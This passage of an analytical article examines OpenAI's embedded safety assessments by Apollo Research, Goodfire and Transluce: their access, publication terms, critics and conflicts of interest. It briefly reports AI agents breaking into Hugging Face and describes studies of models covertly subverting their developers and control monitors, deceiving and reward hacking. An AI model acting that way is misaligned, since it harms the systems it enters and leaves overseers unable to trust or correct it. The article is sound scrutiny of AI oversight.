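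Personal ties also linked the organisations before the move. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and a co-founder, was another of Apollo's official advisers in April 2024. People who already knew and respected each other's research may have moved for the colleagues, the computing resources or the salaries, and their published papers don't show why.

### One client, three assignments

All three organisations can be compared through OpenAI's embedded assessments, in which they share a client. The assessments came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also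 linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessment of its safety controls.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, Goodfire, Transluce and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as the first assessors. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The table gives the terms for the other three.

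| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What unwanted behaviour appears during training runs, and how can OpenAI correct it? | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests? |
| Duration | Four months, with six staff | No end date reported | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
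| Access | Selected models and training checkpoints, code, data, monitoring records and approved employees | Internal models and signals from training | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Main audience | The public, through two reports | OpenAI's own researchers | OpenAI and the public |
| Publication | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | Goodfire will publish some findings as the work proceeds | OpenAI may request redactions; no public results on internal-only models |

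The subjects are close to what each organisation already studied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their own alignment, that of their successors, or the systems that control them. The investigation will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This structure also comes from Apollo, whose *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed six weeks earlier that outside evaluators should try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims.

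Goodfire's researchers will use its own platform to examine what happens inside models as they train, much as its intentional design agenda proposes. Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. This extends Transluce's earlier work on finding behaviours that standard tests miss. Sharing a client did not lead the three organisations to study the same subject. However, OpenAI may have chosen each one for its existing agenda, so the match between that agenda and the new work does not prove that a client has no influence.

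OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the limits on Apollo's work. According to UA.News, Apollo's access covers only agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

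Apollo's publication terms, which thezvi quotes, bar it from publishing what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee could therefore tell Apollo about a problem, but Apollo might have no evidence it could publish if it lacked access to the relevant records.

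*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of Transluce's terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. It provides computing power, devices and workspace, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The two organisations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027.

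The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious of Transluce's restrictions. An unreleased model may be more capable than any the public can use, and OpenAI's staff may already be relying on it. If Transluce finds that an alignment test works on the released models but fails on the internal one, it could publish only the successes. The board committee would learn of the failure, but nobody outside OpenAI could check how the committee responded.

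### Critics of the agreements and OpenAI's reply

Critics' main complaint is that OpenAI broke its promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries the NPR report, adds that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people most likely to know about a problem from contacting Apollo.

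Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made the same complaint. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said embedded auditing will work only if auditors actually get the same access as employees, and not if OpenAI hires them for a specific job. The three know firsthand how the company works with outsiders, but their firing gives them a grievance against it.

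Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its judgement calls for some caution, but the terms it criticises are public. The article also reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent only six days on site in all and had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Transluce will face a similar difficulty, since it has six weeks to examine a large number of transcripts. Its search tool, Docent, may help, but someone still has to read the passages it finds.

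thezvi raises a different objection, that none of the assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor could confirm that a monitor detects subversion in every test without learning that staff had switched the monitor off for an urgent project. Apollo itself had argued for a broader approach in September. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) maintains that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. It points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose well before the final version of a model, so testing only that version could not have caught it. Apollo concluded that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

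OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can get formal statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for assessing the company's important safety claims.

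The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's point about standards is also weaker than it sounds. The industry has no common standard, but OpenAI had proposals to work from, including Apollo's principles and a September open letter on embedded evaluators with more than 200 signatories, which Transluce's *Governance* page lists.

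Even so, the agreements give assessors more control over what they publish than some earlier arrangements did. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account. Under the November terms, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from Apollo's and Transluce's reports, but the assessors keep control of their conclusions and may describe the limits they worked under.

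How useful these rights are depends on their scope, and Apollo's is already disputed. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought this might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion.

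Suppose a developer claims that none of the ten stages of a model's training rewarded subversion, but two of them did. An assessor who examines one stage at random will miss the problem 80% of the time. Finding the problem in even one stage would disprove the claim. An assessor with narrow access can therefore refute a broad safety claim but can hardly confirm one. If Apollo finds nothing, its report will support a claim only about the part of training it saw.

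### Laboratories' own interpretability teams

The interpretability teams inside large AI developers do not depend on donors or on selling tools to outside customers, but they have also turned towards applied work. Google DeepMind's team did so in 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026. Venture capital cannot explain those decisions, so it may not be the main reason for similar decisions at Goodfire.

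Disappointing technical results may explain why organisations with quite different funding, including Anthropic, Google, Goodfire and Apollo, have converged on monitoring. By 2025, researchers across the field could already see that sparse autoencoders lost much of what a model had learned and that their features often detected things no better than simple probes. Models had also become capable enough to cause real incidents, so a tool that worked within a year or two was more valuable than a complete explanation that might take ten.

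The comparison cannot rule out commercial pressure in general, because the laboratories are businesses too. An in-house team that helps fix the next model can defend its budget more easily than one that studies a small network for its own sake. University groups would be a better comparison because they don't sell models or depend on people who do.

Goodfire's history also differs from the laboratories'. It began with a product for editing models and later expanded its basic research by hiring the people who worked on parameter decomposition. Goodfire would have been unlikely to start an expensive search for better units of analysis if investors pushed interpretability steadily towards applications. It may have done so partly because its first product had failed to beat prompting. A company that sells interpretability has to make it work, whereas a laboratory can switch to any other method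 that makes its models safer.

### Beliefs, results and access to models

The founders' beliefs best explain which problems each organisation chose first. Before it had a product or outside investors, Apollo explained why it would study deception, and it kept that focus when its funding changed. Transluce's founders distrusted companies' judgements of their own systems from the start, which made a nonprofit a natural choice. In both cases the belief appears to have come before the funding model. Funders may still have had a large effect that these histories cannot show, because groups whose ideas appealed to no donor or investor would never have become organisations and so are missing from the comparison.

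Technical results explain changes of method better than changes of subject. Apollo's first new interpretability method mostly failed, and its researchers tried another. Goodfire's decision to withdraw its steering tools was both commercial and technical, since customers could compare steering with prompting themselves and choose the cheaper method. When a product competes with a simple alternative, customers and careful scientists will often reach the same verdict, so it is hard to tell from the decision which of them mattered more.

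Access to models is more plausibly a separate influence on what an organisation studies. Goodfire's first platform and Transluce's search for rare behaviours both depended on open-weight models. Apollo could measure reward-seeking across o3's training only because OpenAI provided unreleased versions of the model, which no donor could have bought for Apollo.

A developer can therefore influence outside research without paying for it, because it chooses which checkpoints, records and employees to make available, and this determines which questions outsiders can answer. This affects nonprofits as much as companies. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its assessment, but OpenAI can still refuse a request that would change the result. Transluce has promised to publish its requests, which will reveal such refusals when an ordinary financial disclosure would not.

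Readers could easily mistake the effects of an organisation's access for the effects of its beliefs. If Apollo publishes mainly on reinforcement learning in the next year, it may consider the subject most important, or OpenAI may have provided data on training runs and little about how its staff use models internally. Apollo's earlier proposals help distinguish these explanations. In September it asked for access to procedures as well as models, so if a report omits procedures, the limits of the agreement would be a more likely reason than a lack of interest.

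### Assessing those who pay

An evaluator has a conflict of interest if it could lose money or valuable relationships because of a particular finding. Even if the evaluator is honest, the conflict can affect which questions it asks, how long it keeps looking after a reassuring result, and how strongly it words a criticism. METR's policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), suggests that staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

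Goodfire has the most direct commercial interests of the three. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand why the company's models had caused security breaches. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese summary of that report, adds that a senior OpenAI executive proposed either buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making another commercial arrangement. That price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work.

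Goodfire and OpenAI did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire therefore depends less on OpenAI than a subsidiary would. However, OpenAI remains a possible customer and buyer, so Goodfire has a financial reason not to embarrass it in public. An unfavourable report might also worry other developers considering giving Goodfire similar access.

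For this reason, thezvi is fair to describe Goodfire's assignment as resembling contract work, though that need not be a criticism. OpenAI has said that its own researchers are the main audience, and a contractor who helps them find a fault during training may prevent more harm than an auditor who describes it afterwards. It would be a problem if OpenAI cited Goodfire's presence as evidence that outsiders had independently checked its models.

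Anthropic's stake creates a smaller conflict in the other direction. Anthropic invested $1 million, which was 2% of Goodfire's 2025 round. According to IT之家, this was its first direct investment in another startup. The stake is unlikely to give Anthropic much control over a company that has since raised another $150 million. But Goodfire's researchers will now see internal signals from the training of models that compete with Anthropic's. OpenAI will want strong rules against passing on that information, and those rules may make it harder for Goodfire to publish its findings.

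Apollo's conflict of interest could grow if Watcher, its monitoring product, succeeds. Apollo said in January that it would offer Watcher first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, a description that fits OpenAI and its main competitors. Apollo could therefore be assessing a company's safeguards while trying to sell that company a better one. This would give Apollo reasons both to keep the customer happy and to find fault with the safeguards already in place. Separate research and product teams reduce the problem only if the researchers' budget does not depend on the product's sales.

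Transluce does not currently sell evaluations, and AI developers as organisations gave it nothing in 2025. But 38% of its revenue that year came from people who worked for OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. Their donations were all unrestricted, and Transluce accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a subject. The likely direction of any bias is also unclear, because Transluce received more than five times as much from Anthropic's employees as from OpenAI's, and a critic could as easily suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI as of being too lenient. The more general risk is dependence on a small group of donors with similar views and sources of wealth.

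Bak-Coleman thinks this dependence undermines the independence of the whole field. He traced links among AI companies, their investors, charities associated with effective altruism, and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. He says wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. For example, one METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust a group that assessed oil companies if its money came from a charity funded by those companies' investors.

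His argument is strongest on public trust. People who lose confidence in the companies may reasonably doubt evaluators who share funders and former colleagues with them, even if every evaluator is honest. These links are weaker evidence that findings are biased, since he does not identify a finding that they changed. Some of the overlap is also hard to avoid while few people know how to study these models. Many of the donors he describes give money because they think AI is dangerous, so their influence might lead evaluators to overstate a risk as well as to excuse a company.

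Transluce bars anyone who works for an AI developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, from evaluating that developer's systems. The organisation itself holds no shares in AI developers, and it must disclose funding from a developer's competitors, or their employees, alongside its results. OpenAI's rules for the assessments also provide for conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods. These measures can prevent an individual from profiting directly from a favourable finding, but they do little about an organisation's need to keep its donors, customers or access.

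The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for access, transparency and independence. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI, which should make its report easier to compare with others. But Transluce leads the Forum, so its compliance with the standard is not an outside judgement of its independence. A standard-setting body with no evaluators among its leaders could provide one.

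Another limitation of Transluce's donor figures is that its policy counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave the money. Someone who had left Anthropic but still held most of their wealth in its shares would count as an ordinary donor, despite having nearly the same financial interest in the company's reputation as a colleague who stayed.
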